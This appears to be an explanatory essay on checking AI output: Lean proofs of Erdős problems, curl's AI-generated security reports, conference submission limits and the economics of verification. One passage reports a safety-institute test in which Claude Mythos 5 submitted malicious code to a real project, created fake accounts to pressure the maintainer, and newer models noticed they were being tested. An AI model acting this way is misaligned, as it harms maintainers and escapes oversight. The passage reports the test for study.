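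Lean did not make a mistake in any of these cases. The count fell from nine to four because people compared the statements with the questions.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark fixes the set of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 of the 652 problems then open. Each was interesting enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing public collection. An AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Five AI models then made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

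They designed the check to withstand cheating by the model. The model worked on one isolated computer system, and a clean copy of Lean checked the submission on another. Only the text of the proof passed between them, so the model could not affect the check by tampering with its own copy of Lean. The second system used Comparator, which rejects submissions that alter the statement, use extra axioms or redefine terms.

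Four models resolved none of the 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, one with a proof and one with a counterexample, for $247 and $218. Dividing $300 by a 3% success rate gives roughly $10,000 per success.

The actual cost was higher because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the researchers metered its spending at an older model's rates. Attempts that ran to the limit cost between $545 and $572 each. With this larger budget, the model also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it cost more than $300. Counting it, the run produced three results for about $37,000, or about $12,000 each.

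They also made further attempts, some with larger budgets. The table combines these with the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 | none |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. Given extra tries, the model solved the easiest problems again and again and made no headway on most of the rest, as in the programming experiments of Stroebl and colleagues. Here the extra tries only wasted money, but in those experiments they also let wrong programs through.

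### Why a success rate of 3% is workable

If *f* is practically zero, the expected loss from wrong acceptances is negligible, and a generator is worth using whenever the benefit of a success exceeds the cost per success, *c*/(*pt*). For FrontierMath Erdős, the cost per success is about $10,000, probably less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

Suppose instead that the model had written 68 persuasive proofs in ordinary language, two of them right, and that two referees had each spent ten hours on every proof. That would have taken 1,360 hours, or 680 for each correct proof. If the referees had accepted both right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, they would have accepted about three wrong proofs, and 38% of the accepted proofs would have been right. To raise that share to 95%, they could accept no more than about one in 600 of the wrong proofs.

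Requiring a formal proof can also exclude correct arguments. A model may fail to write one in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's mathematical library. These failures lower the true-pass rate, so the 3% may substantially understate the model's mathematical ability.

Still, Lean handles far more questions than most automatic checks do. Two earlier benchmarks of open problems ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a specially written program can test. Most open problems ask for a general proof, so they don't fit this format. The programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 the maintainers of one of these benchmarks removed two problems because their checkers might not recognise a correct solution.

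### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a released result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions are therefore about 6% of the problems attempted.

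The number of problems an AI system attempted is rarely known. In August, OpenAI published ten results with formal proofs and said that each cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of the October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per released result, including failures, was closer to $1,000 to $11,000.

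Published counts of the formal proofs differ because people counted different things. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalised out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. The 719 is presumably the original 722 minus the three that OpenAI soon withdrew. Leech and colleagues also give 42%, counting manuscripts with a complete Lean proof. Xena Project gives about 45%, counting manuscripts with any Lean code, which would be about 325 of the 722.

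Some of that code covers only part of the paper. Xena Project also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The 290 differs from the 300, perhaps because several manuscripts can concern one theorem. By any of these counts, more than half of the manuscripts lacked a complete formal proof.

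OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena Project. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs and corrected statements to a new citation. It is unclear how many of those 14 had formal proofs.

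The withdrawals are very weak evidence that the machine-checked papers are more reliable. The withdrawals stem from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error placed at random would more likely than not have been in one of those. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

The withdrawals do show that errors can spread when one AI-written paper builds on another. The loss from accepting a wrong proof includes every later result that depends on it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the cascade was unsurprising and that people would probably find more errors.

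Finding them will take a lot of reading. Reviewing all 722 manuscripts as thoroughly as First Proof's referees reviewed theirs would take about 1,400 to 2,200 reviews and, at the same workload per person, about 550 experts. Papers with complete Lean proofs need much less of this work, but someone must still check that the formal statements match the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. In mid-November, Xena Project wrote that people still had not done the necessary tests systematically, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

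### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Erdős problem 728 shows why a person has to look at the statement. The problem is to find how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* while *a*! × *b*! still divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where a factorial such as 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Read literally, the problem has a trivial answer, because if *a* equals *n*, the two products are identical and the excess is *b*, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but he didn't specify how.

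*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof from Aristotle, an AI system by the company Harmonic, based on an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Lean could check that the proof was valid, but people had to decide whether it settled the problem. Participants in the website's forum decided that it answered only one version of the question and counted it as a partial result. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could cover the version they had agreed on, and by January 6 Aristotle had produced a second Lean proof, which the forum accepted.

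Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Problem 333 had been answered in 1977, although the website still listed it as open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397, which AI had also proved, had appeared on a 2012 Chinese test for choosing a school olympiad team. For problem 728, a forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched the literature and found none, but one could still exist.

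Acceptance by Lean also does not show that a result is important, because the kernel applies the same test to every proof. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Other problems were famous, such as one about distances between points in the plane. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture on that problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the question, which Erdős posed in 1946, as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

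Checking the statement is usually easy for someone who knows Lean. But in one AI-generated library, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project post says its author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

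Researchers can collect that kind of evidence on purpose. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the public collection that supplied most of the FrontierMath Erdős statements, recommends accompanying each open problem with easier versions that mathematicians have already solved. If an AI system disproves a version that should be true, a definition is probably wrong. This test takes little work, but it can find only mistakes that affect the easier versions.

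### Has the bottleneck moved to verification?

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that AI has moved the bottleneck in research from having ideas to verifying them. When a model can produce hundreds of plausible arguments, mathematicians run short of time to find out which ones are right and worth knowing. The reaction to OpenAI's release fits this argument. Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians described the release in words such as "overwhelming", and that people outside OpenAI had to do the work of checking the papers.

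Tao is also wary of judging AI by its announced successes, because companies seldom announce their failures or say how much people helped. FrontierMath Erdős supports that caution. The best model failed 97% of the time on problems chosen in advance for their difficulty, so ideas are still scarce for hard problems. Tao's argument is more convincing for the many easier problems where AI can now produce a plausible proof on demand.

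Lean relieves part of this bottleneck, but a formal proof may teach mathematicians very little. People value a proof partly because it explains why something is true and suggests what else might be, and a human reader gets neither from 13 million lines of code. Informal proofs can have the same problem. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quotes a blogger who found that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts.

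Machine checking can be useful before anyone fully understands an argument. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify a difficult proof about which the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts, and the proof needed only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze credited Lean with helping people work through it.

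Problem 728 shows what people can gain from the extra work of translating a formal proof, which by itself establishes only the original result. Sothanaphan thought the Lean proof might be hard to read, so he used ChatGPT to help turn it into ordinary mathematics and then checked everything by hand. Tao observed from the readable version that the method could prove a stronger result. Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work used similar ideas, extended that work to reach much the same conclusions. AI systems solved two related problems within a week, and Sothanaphan then wrote a single theorem that covers all three.

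Some leading experts on formal proof worry about skipping this step. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage. OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism, since its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and exposition in future releases.

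AI can also help with the exposition. The blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer says a colleague asked Claude to rewrite one of the OpenAI papers and got a clearer version. But the rewrite needs its own check, because a Lean proof of the theorem doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

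## Records of AI security reports and code changes

Unlike someone who submits a Lean proof, someone who reports a security flaw usually hasn't already done most of the checker's work. The curl project has counted its security reports since 2019, so its records show how a change in the proportion of valid reports affects the people who check them.

### How curl's base rate fell and recovered

In April 2019 curl began a bug bounty that paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. After five and a half years, Stenberg counted 477 reports. The security team had confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities (15%) and 92 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed 311 as neither.

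In 2025 the curl team confirmed fewer than 5% of the security reports it received. False reports had increased, while people were still reporting genuine flaws at about the same pace. The total confirmed under the bounty rose from 73 to 87 by January 2026, or roughly one a month. By September 2025 the project was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

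Recognisable AI output explains only a small part of the fall. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that it made up about 20% of submissions, and removing it would have raised a 5% base rate to only about 6%. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid its involvement better.

The bounty ended on January 31, 2026. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the share of reports confirmed was back at 15% to 16%, and the volume of reports was about twice that of 2025. Almost every report now involved AI, but most were good.

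| Period | Share confirmed | Reports read per real flaw | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 15% | 6 or 7 | About 6 a month |
| 2025 | Under 5% | More than 20 | 2 to 4 a week |
| Spring 2026 | 15% to 16% | 6 or 7 | More than 1 a day by May |

### Why better reports meant more work

In the early years of the bounty, the team usually dismissed worthless reports in a few minutes, and only long, well-argued ones took much time. A real flaw takes far longer. According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), the team must judge its importance, find out when it first appeared, fix it and publish an advisory. Ordinary bugs also need fixing, and their share of reports rose from 19% under the bounty to about 43% in 2026.

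Suppose checking a report takes the team 4 hours and dealing with a confirmed flaw takes another 20. The team then needs 500 hours for 100 reports that contain 5 real flaws, and 1,400 hours for 200 reports that contain 30. Checking time per real flaw falls from 80 hours to about 27, but the total workload nearly triples.

Reports also arrive unevenly. Eighteen arrived on one day in May 2026, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of May 18, 2026. In June he apologised to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes.

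The number of published vulnerabilities rose accordingly. The April release fixed 8, the June release 18 and the September release 9. *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026), released in October, fixed 24. Another 19 were waiting on December 5 for a release due four days later, according to that day's *Daniel's week*. Publishing them all would bring the year's total to 88. In April Stenberg had predicted about 50, and in May the project had estimated 55.

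Each flaw creates further work because the maintainers also fix it in three older versions of curl. For the October release they had to adapt 55 patches. Nearly all the flaws were of low or medium severity, so each fix brought users a modest benefit.

### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model it considered dangerously good at finding security flaws. The following month, someone with access used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* describes five findings that the model labelled "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug.

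The model reread the relevant source code before recording each finding. This could catch a misread line, but it was not an independent check, and the code alone could not show that the documentation allows the behaviour.

The scan also found about 20 problems that the model classed as ordinary bugs, and hardly any of these were false alarms. The model was therefore much better at identifying bugs than at identifying which of them were vulnerabilities. However, with only one correct vulnerability report out of five, its true precision for vulnerabilities could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

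Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. One objection is that curl is unusually well audited. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest flaws were gone. Stenberg expects that a project that has never used such tools will find a huge number of problems once it does.

But curl still had many undiscovered flaws. The three releases after the scan fixed 51 vulnerabilities, including the memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code, which Stenberg rated as one of curl's worst in a long time. A researcher at Anthropic reported it in September, using the company's OSS-Scanner service. The May scan had found no memory errors, so Mythos missed this one if it was already in the code.

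### Evidence that a maintainer can run

The script or program that Stenberg asks reporters to include is called a reproducer. It spares the team from searching the code for a fault that may not exist, and if the flaw is real, the developers can turn it into a test for the fix. Even an imperfect patch also helps, because it shows which lines the reporter thinks are wrong.

The report of the September memory error included a complete environment for reproducing it. The team confirmed the error within hours, although it depended on a long and delicate sequence of events. Under the bounty, the typical time to confirm a vulnerability was 36 hours.

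Maintainers have to run the evidence that comes with a report, because a generator can invent that too. In May 2025 curl received a report about HTTP/3, a protocol for transferring web data, with a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session. Brockmeier recounts that the supposedly faulty function didn't exist and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

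In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. DARPA announced that the finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

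Success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to real ones. Stenberg pointed out that the organisers could have put old, genuine flaws back into curl but hadn't. He also suspected that the many other problems the tools reported, some of them real, had made the planted ones harder to pick out.

Anthropic's OSS-Scanner sent curl 45 findings with reproducers in November 2026, many of them with patches too. Of these, 41 were real problems, but only 5 were vulnerabilities. Three of the remaining four findings weren't bugs. The last had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability described in the report, according to daniel.haxx.se.

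A reproducer can therefore confirm that a reported behavior occurs without showing whether it is a security problem. AI tools often find combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Somebody who knows how people use curl still has to judge whether an attacker could benefit from the behavior. That judgment also depends on the project's standards, which the team had recently raised for low-severity flaws.

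Calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability delays maintainers' other work, because possible vulnerabilities take priority over everything else. In September 2026 the security company Aisle sent curl 160 problems labelled as ordinary bugs, many with patches. The maintainers chose which to fix and in what order, with no deadline, according to *Daniel's week* of September 25, 2026. If Aisle had called them all vulnerabilities, the team would have had to assess all 160 before doing other work.

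Stenberg says that writing a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job, but with AI it now takes a prompt or two. Asking for one therefore no longer deters people through the effort required. It is still a useful check, because a claim about an imaginary function can't come with a working reproducer.

### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

In January 2026 Stenberg wrote that AI had not caused curl similar trouble with code changes, because the automatic jobs removed the bad ones first. By October the number of AI-assisted changes was rising steeply, and their quality was uneven. In *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, he wrote that he suspected some contributors didn't understand what their AI agents had written. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open changes at a time, whether or not they used AI.

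Tests can't remove all of the work of reviewing code. The experiments with programming tasks showed that some wrong programs pass their tests. A maintainer may also reject a program that works because it duplicates something that already exists, breaks a convention or would be hard to maintain in the long term.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the SWE-bench tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem.

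Maintainers also disagree with one another. The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and METR's estimate of one half accounts for this. The AI systems, which date from 2024 and 2025, had no opportunity to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. Reviewers may reject fewer changes from current systems, particularly if those systems can revise their work.

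An earlier METR study from 2025 found a larger gap. An AI agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of its changes was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests and documentation, and poor formatting. Another AI system could fix many of these problems before a person reviewed the change, so the two METR studies don't imply that half of all passing code is worthless.

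Stenberg finds human reviews of curl's code much better than those by AI bots, partly because people keep a change consistent with the program's design. But when human reviewers have no more objections to a complicated change, the bots often find another problem or two. Humans and bots evidently miss different things, so it is worth using both.

Reviewing beginners' code can also have a later benefit that reviewing a false security report lacks, because some beginners keep contributing. By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and five newcomers had each contributed at least ten changes.

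### Who pays for checking

Let *s* be what it costs somebody to produce and send a report, and let *R* be their reward if the project accepts it. Sending pays on average if:

*p* × *R* > *s*

The formula leaves out the maintainers' time because the sender doesn't pay for it. Curl's bounty paid an average award of about $1,220. If an AI report costs the sender $1 in time and computing, the sender breaks even when one report in 1,220 succeeds. Stenberg estimates that each report takes 1.5 to 12 person-hours, so at that rate the maintainers would spend about 1,800 to 15,000 hours for each real flaw.

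The 2025 base rate was far above that minimum. At 5%, the sender would gain about $60 for every $1 spent, while the maintainers would spend between 30 and 240 hours per real flaw. The sender would have no financial reason to stop, or even to check reports before sending them.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an account by Contrast Security, a company that sells security software, of an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost the same organisation $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and the company has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive. Even so, a business that paid for both the scan and the review would probably filter the findings before showing them to its engineers, while an outsider who sends them to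 volunteers has much less reason to.

The maintainers can't simply refuse to read AI security reports. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed. Declining to publish minor flaws doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a reporter can appeal and another organisation can then give a real flaw its official number.

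### What curl has tried

Ending the bounty reduced *R*, but it is hard to tell how much this helped. Early figures in February suggested that it might make little difference, and the invented reports became rare only in March and April. By then the AI tools had improved, and the project had returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left when the bounty ended. Developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trends, which suggests that better tools were the main reason for the decline.

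Money was only part of the problem in 2025. Other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise in reports. One person at Stenberg's February talk said their project had never offered a bounty but had received 600% more reports. Some senders want credit for a discovery, and many think they are helping.

Bans and reputation penalties mostly failed because a banned sender can open a new account the next day. Asking reporters on a form to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Public shaming had some effect but did not stop the flood of reports.

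A fee would make the sender pay for some of the checking. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if the report is genuine. Someone who is right 90% of the time would gain $8 per report on average, while someone who is right 15% of the time would lose $7. The fee would discourage guessing, but also honest people who are unsure or can't easily pay. Stenberg rejected the idea for that reason and because international payments and refunds would create more work.

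Asking for evidence is more promising, because someone who has found a real flaw can easily provide it and the maintainers can use it. Under its current policy, curl also asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. Stenberg says that anyone who can't write such an explanation doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

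Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that handling minor vulnerabilities in public spreads the work but doesn't reduce it. But if a public report turns out to be an ordinary bug, the maintainers can just change its label. Stenberg found this very convenient during one week in November, when they received eight reports and confirmed none.

The July pause required no emergency action. In August, Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited from it, but he thought it unlikely. A pause delays more reports than it prevents, and by mid-October the maintainers were receiving about ten a day. The pause protected the reviewers, which also matters because they may overlook a serious flaw when exhausted.

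### When a generator puts pressure on its checker

Curl's maintainers already deal with people who argue at length that a minor finding is critical. An AI system can do the same, and it can also pretend to be several people. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the incident and reports that no harm resulted.

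The test shows that a generator can try to raise a human checker's false-pass rate directly, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. A maintainer may treat praise from three strangers as three independent opinions when all three accounts belong to the system that wrote the change. This kind of pressure can't alter the result of an automatic test. It also can't remove a requirement that a second, known maintainer approve every change, provided that nobody waives the requirement for a persistent contributor.

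The institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to a project where nothing suggests they are being watched.

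## Surveys and submission counts on the capacity to check

Even when each proposal takes little time to check, too many proposals can overwhelm the people checking them. The curl maintainers' July pause was one response to this problem. Scientists and conference organisers now describe similar pressure.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a team of reviewers can examine an average of 10 proposals a week, one after another. Proposals arrive at random, and some take longer to examine than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time in weeks between a proposal's arrival and the team's decision is:

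average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Each check takes a tenth of a week on average in every row, yet a rise from 8 arrivals to 9.5, less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. This happens because the team can't save unused hours from a slow week for a busy one. When a team is nearly full, a little extra capacity shortens the delay a lot. At 9.5 arrivals, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average delay from two weeks to about five days.

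If 15 proposals arrive each week, the backlog grows by about 5 a week, and the team eventually has to stop checking them all. Suppose half of the proposals are right, and the check accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, for a precision of 95%. If the team rejects a third of the proposals unread, precision stays at 95%, but the share of right proposals it accepts falls from 90% to 60%. If it instead accepts that third unread, precision falls to 72%. It could also spend less time on each proposal, which would probably increase both kinds of error.

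### What scientists report about their backlogs

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample of this size. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

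The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

The survey can show where scientists feel held up, but not that AI caused the delay, because it had no comparison group working without AI. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. People also judge time savings poorly, as the programmers in METR's first trial showed. The figures on checking are perhaps more credible than the seven-hour figure, since a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate how much checking its customers do.

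A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily worse. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that the study did not examine the hypotheses' quality, but he suspects that many are worth considering. If a laboratory's list grows from 20 to 40 and the number of good ideas stays at 5, the laboratory can still discover everything it could before. But if it can't tell which ideas are good and picks experiments at random, its success rate falls from 25% to 12.5%.

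Usage records avoid some of the problems of memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. This figure doesn't measure how much output they checked, because asking for clarification isn't a check and the chat doesn't record whether a scientist ran the code or looked up the reference.

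### Conferences that ration submissions

Conferences can't let a queue grow, because they have to choose papers by a fixed date. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In November 2026, STOC's public list for the 2027 meeting showed 1,665. Authors had to submit by November 2 and will hear the result on February 1, so the committee has three months however many papers arrive. It has 99 members, or about 17 papers for each member, compared with 8 if there had been 800. (Outside reviewers share the reading.)

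According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions to the latest editions of two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

STOC now limits each author to five submissions. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the total exceeded its forecast despite the limit. A cap on submissions per author does not limit the number of authors. ICLR caps each author at 20 submissions, but fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number the year before, and the organisers say the cap is mainly meant to stop spam and evasion of a second rule.

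That second rule limits each author to one submission that has no author qualified to review other people's papers. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified author, and about 40% of those had an author who had submitted several such papers. The rule would therefore have affected at most 8% of that year's submissions, though the organisers expected this group to be much larger for 2027. Of the papers with no qualified author, ICLR rejected a quarter without a full review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But many were excellent, so refusing them all would have lost good work. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who did not help write the paper.

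STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the paper. If the authors don't send one, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn. This makes each submission more work for the sender, as preparing a reproducer once did for people who reported flaws to curl. It need not take reviewers any extra time, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets them choose whether to watch. Watching each video once would take about 700 hours in total.

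The video tests whether an author understands the paper, not whether the paper is right. An author can explain a mistaken proof clearly or a correct one poorly. The committee says it mainly evaluates the paper, yet it allows reviewers to reject a paper solely for a poor talk. That will save time but cause some wrong rejections. The policy makes more sense given that the conference also wants speakers who can answer questions.

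Preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, have a similar problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv began to accept survey articles only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's moderators, but it moves the checking to journals and conferences that are also short of reviewers.

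Submission counts are firmer evidence than a survey, because nobody has to remember or estimate anything. But they don't show how many papers AI helped to write, or whether reviews have become worse. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so one paper may appear in several totals. ICLR's organisers note that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could do much research. STOC's figures point more clearly to AI, since submissions were steady for two years and then doubled.

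### Checking part of a long document

A reviewer who can't read a whole document may check a sample of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how strongly a sample with no false claims supports the conclusion that the whole document is free of errors. Suppose a document is equally likely to be free of errors or to contain exactly two false claims. The reviewer picks claims at random, judges each one correctly, and accepts the document if every claim in the sample is true.

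Suppose a document has 10 claims, 2 of them false, and the reviewer checks a sample of 5. The reviewer misses the first false claim with probability 5/10 and, having missed it, misses the second with probability 4/9. The false-pass rate is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. The true-pass rate is 100%, so precision is 1/(1 + 0.22), or 82%. The table shows the same calculation for longer documents.

| Claims in the document | Precision after 5 checks | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
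|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 53% | 40 | 53 |

The reviewer has to check half of the claims in a document to reach 80% confidence, whatever its length. At five minutes a claim, that takes 25 minutes for 10 claims and 3 hours 20 minutes for 80. Checking five of the 80 claims raises the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 53%.

With five checks per document, the share of all documents that pass rises from 61% when each document has 10 claims to 94% when each has 80. A manager who watched only the pass rate would think that the AI's work had improved, when the AI had only added more true statements to documents that still contained the same two errors.

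Spot checks are much better at detecting a document that is unreliable throughout. If a fifth of the claims in a bad document are false, five checks give 76% precision for documents of 80 claims. Spot checks therefore suit a generator that invents material freely, but not one that is nearly always right and occasionally makes a serious mistake.

Bańka and Chudziak also built documents from claims that other researchers had labelled as supported or not, and simulated random audits of them. The results were almost certain to match the formula, because the simulation used the labels as a perfect checker. Real reviewers make mistakes, and if a reviewer overlooks 30% of the false claims in the sample, 40 checks of the 80-claim document give 70% precision instead of 80%.

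The assumption of even odds is also optimistic for long documents. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being true, 90% of documents with 10 claims are free of errors, but only 45% of those with 80 claims are. But a reviewer who knows where errors tend to occur can do much better than by checking claims at random. For example, if a generator's only false statements are invented citations, the reviewer only has to check the 12 citations in a report.

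### The prediction that people will stop checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar idea to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verification depends on people's time and experience and falls much more slowly. They use these costs to divide work into four zones.

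| | People can afford to verify the result | People can't afford to verify the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation becomes cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top row. Catalini and colleagues expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow because AI systems will take on longer tasks whose results are harder to judge. They predict that firms will increasingly use this work without verifying it.

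Suppose a report costs $60 to write and $30 to check. A firm that skips the check cuts its costs by a third. If AI reduces the cost of writing to $1, skipping the check cuts costs by 97%, and a firm that checks will struggle to match the price of one that doesn't.

The harm may also fall on somebody else. Suppose a firm earns $100 per report before paying $30 for a check, and an unchecked report causes an average of $50 of harm, of which the firm bears $10. The firm makes $70 if it checks and $90 if it doesn't. The report's total value, including the harm to others, is $70 with a check and $50 without one. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would choose to check. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms bear such losses.

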